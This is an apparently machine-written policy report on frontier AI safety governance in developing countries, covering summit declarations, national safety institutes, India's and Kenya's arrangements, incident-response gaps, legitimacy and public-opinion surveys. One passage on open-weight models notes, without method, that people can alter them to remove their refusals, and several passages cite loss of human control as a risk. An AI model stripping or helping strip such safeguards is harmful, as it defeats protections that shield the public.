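Finland saw the Bridgetown summit as a success for its own text. Lulu Ranne, the Finnish minister responsible for communications, said the summit had heeded the September Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Her ministry said the main message was that AI should be well governed and its benefits shared more evenly among countries. Mottley, too, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The organisers had devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and languages, so supporters of controls had to discuss controls alongside developing countries' usual demands.

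### A change of mind or a better offer

The signatures are little evidence that developing countries have changed their minds. Of the eight that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Kenya was on the September Call's launch list. Kenya had also signed at Seoul, so its position was consistent. South Africa, Sierra Leone and Barbados appear as new supporters of work on frontier safety, but none signed at Bletchley or Seoul. The hosts chose the guests at both, so these countries may have held similar views for years without being asked.

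The clearest change was in France. In February 2025 it hosted a summit whose statement omitted frontier models, and in November 2026 one whose signatories named biological weapons and loss of control. The events of 2026, including the restrictions on Mythos and the warnings from developers, probably did more than any diplomatic offer to bring the subject back.

The offer to developing countries improved in some respects. Earlier texts promised capacity-building in general terms. In the autumn of 2026, leaders and summit participants discussed shared evaluations, warnings between governments, responsibility for cross-border damage and regional computing pools. A finance ministry that had wondered in June what Mythos could do to its payment system would find these measures more useful than another statement about inclusion. But the three texts provide no money, and none gives a country without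 frontier developers an enforceable right to a warning or a test result.

The general debate suggests that most speakers still wanted a say in the rules and affordable access to the technology. Some were now willing to discuss controls on frontier models as part of a deal that included both. Pakistan said so most plainly, and its support would depend on who holds the power to slow development and who may use the models in the meantime. Argentina rejected such a deal. The positions of Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria would be clearer if the UN published the names behind its count of 32.

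## Whether signing led to national safety institutions

A government that takes frontier risk seriously needs people who can test a model, judge someone else's test results or act on a warning. Nine developing countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement or both, but by late 2026 only India had announced an AI safety institute, which works mainly as a set of funded research projects. None of the nine appears to have run its own tests of a frontier model for severe risks.

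### What the nine signatories have built

In the table, an organisation is an AI safety body only if its main task is to test advanced AI or study its risks. Data protection authorities, general research centres and ministries with an AI strategy do not qualify.

| Country | AI safety body, late 2026 | Created | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Tests of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
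| Brazil | None known | – | – | – | None known |
| Chile | None known | – | – | – | None known |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Government programme, no statute | Shares ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) over five years; no known staff figure | None known |
| Indonesia | None known | – | – | – | None known |
| Kenya | None known, but has a seat in the international network | Seat since November 2024 | – | – | Took part in joint tests of open-weight models |
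| Mexico | None known | – | – | – | None known |
| Nigeria | None known | – | – | – | None known |
| Philippines | None known | – | – | – | None known |
| Rwanda | None known | – | – | – | None known |

One country in nine has announced an institute, but none is known to have an institute that employs its own staff and has tested a frontier model. A ministry could be running a small team without publicity. The summit texts did not require anyone to create an institute, so the countries without one have not broken a promise.

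### India's AI Safety Institute

In 2024, India's government consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on the scope and operating model of an AI safety institute, according to an answer given in parliament's upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, announced the institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design. The hub sits within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that take on projects funded by the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI component.

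India's government calls for proposals, a committee picks the winners, and the winners do the work with their own researchers. This is cheap and quick to start, and it uses expertise the country already has. Singapore also built on an existing institution, but it chose a single university centre, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes. India's design leaves it unclear who would examine a new American model in the week of its release.

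Official documents conflict on whether India's AI Safety Institute exists. In *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the ministry lists the institute among the things it has launched, but elsewhere says that India "will establish" it. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (February 2026) still counts it among the new institutions that India's guidelines recommend. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times (October 2026), treated it as something India lacked.

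Vaishnaw's description of the institute probably explains the confusion. He called it "a virtual network of institutions", each working on a particular problem, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. The projects are real, but the institute may not be a separate organisation with its own director, staff and laboratory.

The Mission allots Safe and Trusted AI ₹20.46 crore of its ₹10,371.92 crore budget over five years, or only about 0.2%, according to the ministry's figures in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology report. It set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies. Britain, by comparison, initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute.

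Actual spending may be lower still. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, reports that the government cut its estimate of the whole Mission's spending for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. Much of the money so far has subsidised computing power, and more than 85% of that subsidy went to developers of Indian generative models.

### What the Indian projects study

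The government has selected 13 projects in two rounds. If they shared the entire five-year budget equally, each would get about $180,000, enough for a small university team but far too little for a laboratory that tests frontier models.

The first round drew more than 2,000 responses and produced eight projects, on themes including bias, privacy, explainable AI and algorithm auditing tools. One team, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Roorkee, has developed an early method for balancing training data so that a model treats groups more fairly. Another, at IIT Jodhpur, works on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it. Developers could in principle use this to remove dangerous biological knowledge, but they could also use it to delete personal data.

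The second round attracted more than 400 proposals and produced five projects, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Three detect deepfakes, including cloned voices and forged signatures. A fourth measures gender bias in language models that give farming advice. The fifth, Anvil, is the closest to frontier safety. The Tribune describes it as a tool for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points) and for assessing the safety of large language models.

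Perhaps two of the 13 projects could help address severe risks, and neither is described as testing whether an AI model could help someone develop biological weapons or could escape human control. The choice of subjects is defensible, because deepfakes already harm Indians and foreign institutes are unlikely to study gender bias in farming advice. But it leaves India with an institute that works on "safety" in the broad sense Indian ministers use and does little work on the dangers described at Bletchley and Seoul.

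The institute could still gain a larger role. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) assign it technical validation and safety research to support a policy committee and a governance group. In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models as a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

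Some in Indian industry want more testing. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured, who wants a regulator that can investigate incidents and delay an unsafe release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary because India mostly uses systems built elsewhere, but he considers independent testing the country's most urgent need. Padmanabhuni has a commercial interest in testing, but Mangalwedhe's support for it is harder to dismiss because he opposes heavy regulation.

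### Kenya's seat in the international network

In the leaders' declaration at Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to launch an international network to speed up the science of AI safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Kenya was not among them, because it had signed only the ministers' statement.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with Kenya as a founding member. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only member that had not joined the Seoul leaders' declaration. India is not on the list, although at the time Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* predicted that an Indian institute would work as part of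 the network.

The United States was the first chair. The Kenya News Agency reports that participants spent two days discussing synthetic content risks, the testing of foundation models (large models that others adapt for many uses) and risk assessment for advanced systems. Philip Thigo, a diplomat, represented Kenya in these technical discussions.

Kenya has little at home to support its seat. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, and Kenya does not appear to have created one since. The plans for African AI safety that Thigo described to Capital FM in September 2026 did not include one. The International Science Council (2026) notes that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019. Most of the money for Kenya's AI research comes from foreign grants and multinational companies.

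Membership has still given Kenya some practical experience. In 2025 it joined other members in a Singapore-led test of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. More capable models existed at the time, and taking part in a joint test requires much less than running a laboratory.

Kenyan universities could provide some of the missing staff. In July 2026 an AI centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology became a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, according to JKUAT (2026). The network covers much more than safety, so the centre would need money and a clear assignment from the government before it could test models for the state.

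### The network's new name

After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the network's coordinator and Kenya remained a member. The description of its aims mentions trust, innovation, jobs and business opportunities.

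The network's new name contains neither "safety" nor "institutes". Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and dropping it from the network's name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The technical work may not have changed much, because testing whether a model can help make a weapon is still measurement. But a network devoted to measurement can also measure accuracy or productivity, and its name no longer gives members a reason to put catastrophic risk first.

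Dropping "institutes" from the network's name spared Kenya the awkwardness of being a member without having an institute. It also removed a source of pressure to create one, since a Kenyan official asking the treasury for funding could once have argued that membership implied having an institute. Under the new name, the better argument is that the country needs scientists who can contribute to the network's measurements.

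### The other seven countries

Brazil's AI bill, which Congress has not passed, would have the data protection authority coordinate AI regulation. This might give the country a reason to hire AI testers. Chile has a publicly supported AI research centre, which has led work on a Latin American language model, and a national cybersecurity agency that began work in 2025, but neither is mainly an AI safety body. Mexico, which signed only at Seoul, created a digital agency in 2025 to modernise public services.

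The Philippine trade department launched an AI research centre in July 2024, less than two months after the Seoul summit. Its purpose is to help Philippine industry use AI, which makes a link to the summit less likely. Indonesia has left most institutional work on AI safety to the regional network that Malaysia proposed.

Nigeria opened a national centre for AI and robotics in 2020, three years before the Bletchley Declaration, and its planned National AI Trust is at too early a stage to count as a safety institution. Rwanda's national AI policy, which also predates the declaration, included plans for an office for responsible AI in the technology ministry. Segun and colleagues' finding applies to both countries, so even if Rwanda set up that office, it was not a dedicated safety body in 2025.

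### Did the signatures cause anything?

If signing led governments to build institutions, signatories should have more of them than similar countries that did not sign. Only one of the nine signatories has announced an institute, which is too few for a useful comparison. Two governments that signed at neither Bletchley nor Seoul have taken on more institutional work than most of the nine. Malaysia proposed Southeast Asia's safety network and agreed to host the secretariat, and Eswatini has launched the AI standards centre that Omelo reported on. Neither the network nor the centre is a frontier-testing institute.

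The timing of India's decisions is slightly stronger evidence that signing led to national institutions. India approved its Safe and Trusted AI programme in March 2024, four months after Bletchley, and announced its safety institute eight months after Seoul. But an Indian government think tank had published principles for responsible AI in 2021, so official interest predated the summits.

Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with the creation of national institutes, naming those in Britain and the United States. Hosting a summit is a more convincing explanation for India's institute than signing a text. Every government that has hosted one of the main summits has announced an institute: Britain at Bletchley, South Korea later in 2024, and France and India within days of each other in January 2025, shortly before they co-chaired the Paris summit. Hosts face questions about what they are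 doing at home, and announcing an institute helps answer them. The other three hosts are rich, however, so the evidence that this pattern applies to the Global South depends heavily on India.

Money explains much of the difference between rich and poor signatories, but not why Brazil and Indonesia have no institute like India's, since either could afford $2.4 million over five years. They would struggle to fund one like Britain's, with highly paid specialists and large amounts of computing power.

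Expertise matters too. India could distribute projects among its institutes of technology, an option Rwanda largely lacks. Brazil also has strong universities, so expertise is not enough unless a minister wants to use it.

Foreign partners can help a government start a national safety institution, but they can also reduce the pressure to build one. Kenya's agreement with Anthropic could do both. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, points out that the company had named Kenya in its threat report only days before. Kenya can learn a lot from a developer that monitors misuse of its own models, but that developer cannot give it an independent opinion of them.

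Domestic politics probably explains the form of India's institute better than any summit text. Vaishnaw wants technology to "evolve first", with regulation to follow, and a network of research projects fits that preference because it cannot delay a product or fine a company. Voters are also familiar with deepfakes. A laboratory for biological risk would cost more and have less to show the public, because success would mean that nothing happened.

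The signatures themselves probably had very little effect. The summits gave India a model to copy and an occasion to announce its own version, and they gave Kenya the contacts that led to a seat. Documents linking a signature to a budget decision could change this judgement, but none of the nine governments is known to have published any.

### The gap in incident response

Global Issues relayed a count from the *World Development Report 2026* of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The World Bank classes more than 80 economies as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so an average high-income country has about as many teams as all the low-income countries together, and most low-income countries have none. The totals don't measure the teams' quality. They may also overstate the gap between governments if they include company teams, which are more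 common in rich countries.

These figures also leave out middle-income countries, which include most of the nine signatories. Of the nine, only Rwanda has usually been classed as low-income, and Chile is high-income. India, Kenya and Nigeria all have national response teams. The worst shortage is therefore mostly in countries that neither Britain nor South Korea invited to sign anything.

### Institutes, regional centres and cybersecurity teams

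A national institute is a poor measure of preparedness because different dangers require different organisations, as India's experience with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model illustrates. In July 2026, S. Krishnan of the electronics ministry said India was negotiating with Washington for access through Project Glasswing. Officials were already testing critical systems with models they could get, which he estimated could do 60–70% of the work, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

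By October the national cybersecurity team, CERT-In, had access to Mythos and was using it to look for software flaws in an isolated environment with limited data, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). CERT-In was testing Indian software rather than the safety of Mythos itself. For a finance ministry worried about its payment system, though, testing the software is more urgent. Krishnan's estimate suggests that poorer countries could do much of this work without special access.

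A cybersecurity team is well placed to receive warnings about software flaws because it already works with banks and ministries, but it is less useful against a pathogen made with AI's help. The best national defence against such a pathogen is a public health system that detects unusual outbreaks, and a country could improve its disease surveillance without employing anyone to test AI models.

Tests of the models themselves make more sense at regional level. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share one set of Kiswahili tests, and a developer is more likely to give early access to one African centre than to dozens of national ones. Segun and colleagues propose an African institute partly for such work, and the regional computing pools discussed in Barbados could supply the processors. But members of a shared centre must agree on a host and a budget, which has already slowed Southeast Asia's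 network. They would also hesitate to show their neighbours the weaknesses in their own tax or payment software, so each country should test that software itself.

A country as large as India still has a case for a national institute. According to the caption to the Hindustan Times article, others will define AI safety for the developing world if India waits. India has the researchers to challenge a foreign threshold or repeat a foreign test, and it would have more influence over both if it could publish its own results. Rwanda would gain less from a separate institute and would do better to place one or two specialists in a regional centre.

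For most of the nine, whether a safety institute exists is a less useful test than whether a named office would receive a warning about a dangerous model and could act on it the same day. India's CERT-In comes closest to meeting that test. Kenya and Nigeria have teams that could handle such warnings, but neither country is known to have an arrangement for receiving them from a frontier developer. Kenya's agreement with Anthropic could include one if both sides agreed to add it.

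## Whether frontier-safety rules can gain legitimacy in the Global South

Governments that have done so little to implement non-binding texts will not automatically follow stricter rules. Much would depend on legitimacy, the belief among those affected by a rule that its makers acted fairly and that people should follow it. In July 2026 two civil society coalitions declared that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). They objected to corporate power and the use of Southern labour and minerals, not to safety tests, but frontier rules from the same few countries and companies would probably meet the same suspicion.

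### What legitimacy would look like

People may accept a rule because they had a say in making it, because officials apply it fairly, or because its results serve them. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

The clearest sign that Global South countries had a say in frontier safety would be voting seats on an international body that tests models and sets danger thresholds. No such body exists, and companies mostly set their own thresholds. Membership of existing forums is lopsided, with only G7 members party to all seven main AI initiatives, according to a 2024 UN estimate cited by Chesterman. An advisory seat, like those on the *International AI Safety Report*, gives a country less power than a vote because advisers cannot block decisions.

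A fair procedure would treat all developers equally. If an American, a Chinese and an Indian model reach the same score on a test of biological knowledge, their developers should face the same delay, receive written reasons and be able to appeal. The US government's order of June 2026 did not meet this standard because it came without detailed reasons.

Good outcomes would include access to test results, software for testing models in local languages, and early warnings. A central bank could count the days between when a developer discovers a dangerous ability and when a warning arrives.

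Good results alone may be enough to earn legitimacy when people can see them, as with a medicine that works. But if no model ever helps anyone make a pathogen, a minister in Jakarta cannot tell whether the rules worked or were unnecessary. She would have to trust the people who made and applied the rules, so having a say in them and a fair procedure matters more than it does for medicines.

### Whether the rules need these countries

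Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that the rules could not work without the South's cooperation, which would make legitimacy there matter more in practice. Their paper, which predates the CIGI study that Abungu also led, focuses on how countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether dangerous AI emerges at all. Some of its four claims have held up better than others.

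Companies may train highly capable models in data centres in the Global South. A 2023 paper proposes that host governments require reports of large training runs, inspect the sites and penalise companies that fail to report. It treated 10 megawatts as enough power to train the most capable models. That much power would now run only several thousand advanced chips, while the largest clusters have hundreds of thousands.

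India could still become a training location. Joshi (2026) reports in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that in February 2026 an Emirati state-owned group agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer there with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules on data. If that figure refers to the arithmetic used in training, the machine would need nearly five months at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. At the efficiency of real training runs, it might need a year. Indian reporting rules could therefore cover training runs of that size, but Washington would keep some control over the supply of chips.

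The claim about open models has held up best. Abungu and colleagues pointed to a technique that cuts the memory needed to adapt a large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on one chip. Developers in Uganda and Indonesia now build on open-weight models, and people can alter such models to remove their refusals. Abungu and colleagues want anyone who adapts the most advanced models to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. A ministry could enforce that against a registered company, but could hardly enforce it against a person with a single chip, who might be in any country.

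The argument that paying data labellers more would reduce catastrophic risk has weakened, though the case for better pay does not depend on that risk. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and in 2023 much of the routine work went to countries such as Kenya, where one contractor paid about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested raising wages and taxes in the industry, partly to make highly capable AI more expensive to build. Since then, developers have relied more on feedback from other AI models, tasks that a computer can check, and specialist labellers. They could easily absorb higher Kenyan wages, as Abungu and colleagues conceded they might. Making human feedback more expensive could also reduce safety, because developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

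The paper expects Southern countries to influence multilateral rules, as they have in other fields. So far, their votes at the UN have helped set up its scientific panel but have not changed what companies must test. The paper also warns that governments might come to see highly capable AI as crucial to development and so support looser international rules. The New Delhi declaration and India's claim to a right to its own models suggest that this view has become more common.

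The paper is right about a few countries with large computing plans, such as India. But Rwanda or Bangladesh would matter mainly through their votes and how people there use open models.

### What earlier bargains delivered

Abungu and colleagues draw mainly on two precedents, climate change and drug patents, and briefly discuss nuclear weapons. In each case, developing countries accepted restrictions in return for promises, so whether those promises were kept may indicate how far these countries could rely on similar promises about AI.

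In the climate negotiations, governments agreed to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Developing countries insisted that rich countries, which had emitted the most, should do more and help to pay. India led the push to put these "common but differentiated responsibilities" into the Paris Agreement of 2015. Under the agreement, developed countries should lead with cuts across their whole economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such cuts. Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, but by the OECD's count they first reached that sum in 2022, and much of it was loans. The United States has left the agreement twice.

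India had bargaining power in the Paris climate talks because it was the world's third-largest emitter, and a deal without it would have achieved much less. It has no comparable leverage over frontier AI, since the United States and China could agree to test their companies' models without India. The Global Digital Justice Forum and its partner coalition want governments to apply differentiated responsibilities to AI too. This principle would be a sensible way to decide who pays for testing, but a poor reason to test a latecomer's models less strictly, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous wherever it was built.

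The patent bargain began with TRIPS, the 1994 trade agreement that required countries to protect patented inventions, including medicines, for at least 20 years. In return, developing countries got extra time to comply and, from the wider trade deal, a promise of better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods. Textile quotas ended on schedule in 2005, but farm markets opened less than many exporters had hoped.

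As HIV spread, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health should come before patents. At Doha in 2001, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that a government may license a company to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. In 2003 they allowed countries without suitable factories to import such copies. Brazil and Indonesia used compulsory licences for HIV drugs, and competition from Indian manufacturers helped cut the price of a year's treatment from more than $10,000 to under $100. The import scheme was a disappointment, as Rwanda is the only country known to have completed a purchase under it.

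Permission to copy a closed frontier model is useless without the weights, which the developer keeps secret. A patent, by contrast, discloses the invention, so a capable factory mainly needs permission to copy an HIV drug. A copied model might also help an attacker, which a copied HIV drug cannot do.

The nuclear bargain is the harshest of these precedents. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they were to get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers undertook to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Much of the help arrived, although suppliers restricted the most sensitive technology. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have them. The treaty still divides those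 five from everyone else, so Abungu and colleagues are too generous when they write that non-aligned states "significantly democratized" it at its review conferences. India considers the treaty discriminatory and has never signed it.

Model weights are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can measure, because a thief can copy them like any other file. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also mainly restrains states that lack the weapon, while the tests in the September 2026 Call would restrain companies that already have the technology. Limits on chip sales or open weights would be more like the treaty, because countries without frontier models would give something up in exchange for promises.

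The Doha concession was probably the most useful in these cases, because it let countries obtain medicines that Indian factories could already make. Promises that depended on the later goodwill of powerful states, such as those on climate finance and disarmament, were kept late or only in part. A government negotiating over AI would therefore gain more from a firm right to run and adapt most open-weight models, or to receive test results, than from another pledge of capacity-building.

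### What the public thinks

The best survey for comparing the five countries is from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) uses national samples totalling 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, an average of about 1,200 per country. Pollsters interviewed people in the five countries face to face between January and April 2025, so the results include people who are not online.

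Respondents were asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel" and how much they trusted various countries and the EU "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The trust columns combine the answers "a lot" and "some".

| Country | Heard nothing about AI | More excited | Equally excited and concerned | More concerned | Trust own country | Trust US | Trust China |
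|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 10% | 37% | 48% | 36% | 35% | 32% |
| India | 35% | 16% | 39% | 19% | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 14% | 49% | 32% | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| Kenya | 49% | 17% | 43% | 31% | 54% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 20% | 36% | 24% | 46% | 79% | 79% |

Mainly excited people did not outnumber mainly concerned ones in any of the five countries, which is at odds with the common picture of the Global South as enthusiastic about AI. But the question was about daily life and did not measure concern about severe risk, since someone afraid of losing a job would give the same answer as someone afraid of engineered diseases.

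Kenyans and Nigerians trusted the United States, China and the EU to regulate AI more than they trusted their own countries. This finding weakens the assumption that people will reject a rule because foreigners wrote it. However, Poushter and colleagues found that this trust closely followed people's general opinion of each country or bloc. About half of Kenyans had also never heard of AI, and the interviews took place more than a year before Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models.

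Evidence on severe risk is thinner. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria but not Kenya. Loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears overall. Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to benefit society on balance, and Indians and Brazilians were also near the top. The results suggest that people can expect benefits and still fear a catastrophe, but the article gives no question wording or national figures for those fears, so readers cannot tell how many Nigerians or Indians share them.

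Online surveys tend to make the public look better informed and more engaged than it is. Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly* reports that 65% of Indians were excited about AI and 66% nervous in a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos. At about the same time, Pew's interviewers found that 35% of Indians had heard nothing about AI and that 26% gave no answer on how it made them feel. Pew also worded its question differently, making people weigh excitement against concern.

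Ipsos repeated its survey in March and April 2026 with 23,532 adults in 32 countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that almost equal numbers were excited and nervous about AI, and that many people were both. Ipsos acknowledges that its Indian respondents are more urban and of a higher social class than India's population as a whole. Their answers are useful for understanding customers for AI products, but they are poor evidence of whether rural Indians would accept a safety rule.

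People may be more open to shared rules than their leaders' speeches on sovereignty suggest. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) found that 81% of Indians, 72% of Kenyans, 71% of Nigerians and 64% of Brazilians supported international cooperation even if it meant compromising on some national interests. The global figure was 55%, and Indonesia's was lower. The question was not about AI, and people often support cooperation in general but oppose a particular sacrifice.

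Better data may come soon. Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, write that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI exist yet, but that Gallup is collecting them in more than 140 countries. For frontier safety, the most useful question would be whether people would accept a longer wait for new models to allow testing before release.

### The case against a broad bargain

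Promises of access could spread dangerous capabilities. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Wider access to a model like Mythos carries a similar risk, and people may learn something even from reading test questions about pathogens.

Negotiators can reduce this danger by specifying what they share. Warnings, language tests and summaries of test results would give an attacker fairly little help. The weights of restricted models and the most hazardous test questions should go only to institutions that can protect them, which would exclude many poor states for some time. Saying so during the negotiations would be better than promising full access and withdrawing the offer later.

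Inclusion may also be cosmetic. A host can invite more ministers and put them on a panel without giving them any more say in decisions. Evidence of real influence would be an objection from a country without frontier developers that changed a threshold or delayed a release, and there is no known case of either.

Even advocates of inclusion sometimes treat it as a way to win agreement to rules they already favour. Abungu and colleagues recommend involving Southern countries early, partly because excluding them would create suspicion and weaken support for any proposal. They also suggest using aid and loan conditions to persuade governments to tax the labelling industry. A tax adopted under such pressure might reduce risk, but the government would have had little say in it.

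Others doubt that frontier rules need wide consent, since waiting for 193 governments to agree would be reckless if the danger is close. If the United States and China required proper tests of every frontier model, people in Kenya would be safer whether or not Kenya had voted for the requirement. Rules also spread without a vote. Okolo and Raji describe how the EU's data protection law became a model for other countries, although critics say it does not fit some of those countries' social norms or enforcement capacity.

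The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, supports part of this argument. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, and it dealt with chemicals that a fairly small number of companies made. But its negotiators gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for substitutes. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Their consent was worth paying for because both could have expanded their own production of the chemicals.

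Frontier AI may move in the same direction as more countries acquire computing power and more suppliers compete for their business. Dhanani (2026) writes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are giving Southern countries new choices as they build their AI sectors. A government that considers American restrictions unfair may increasingly be able to buy elsewhere.

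How much a frontier-safety rule needs the Global South's consent depends on who has to obey it. The United States and China can require their own companies to test models before release, and they should not wait for a global agreement. Limits on chips, open weights or who may train a large model would also bind countries that have no frontier developers. Unless those countries had helped to write the limits and received something of value in return, they would have good reason to resist, and some could get around the limits.
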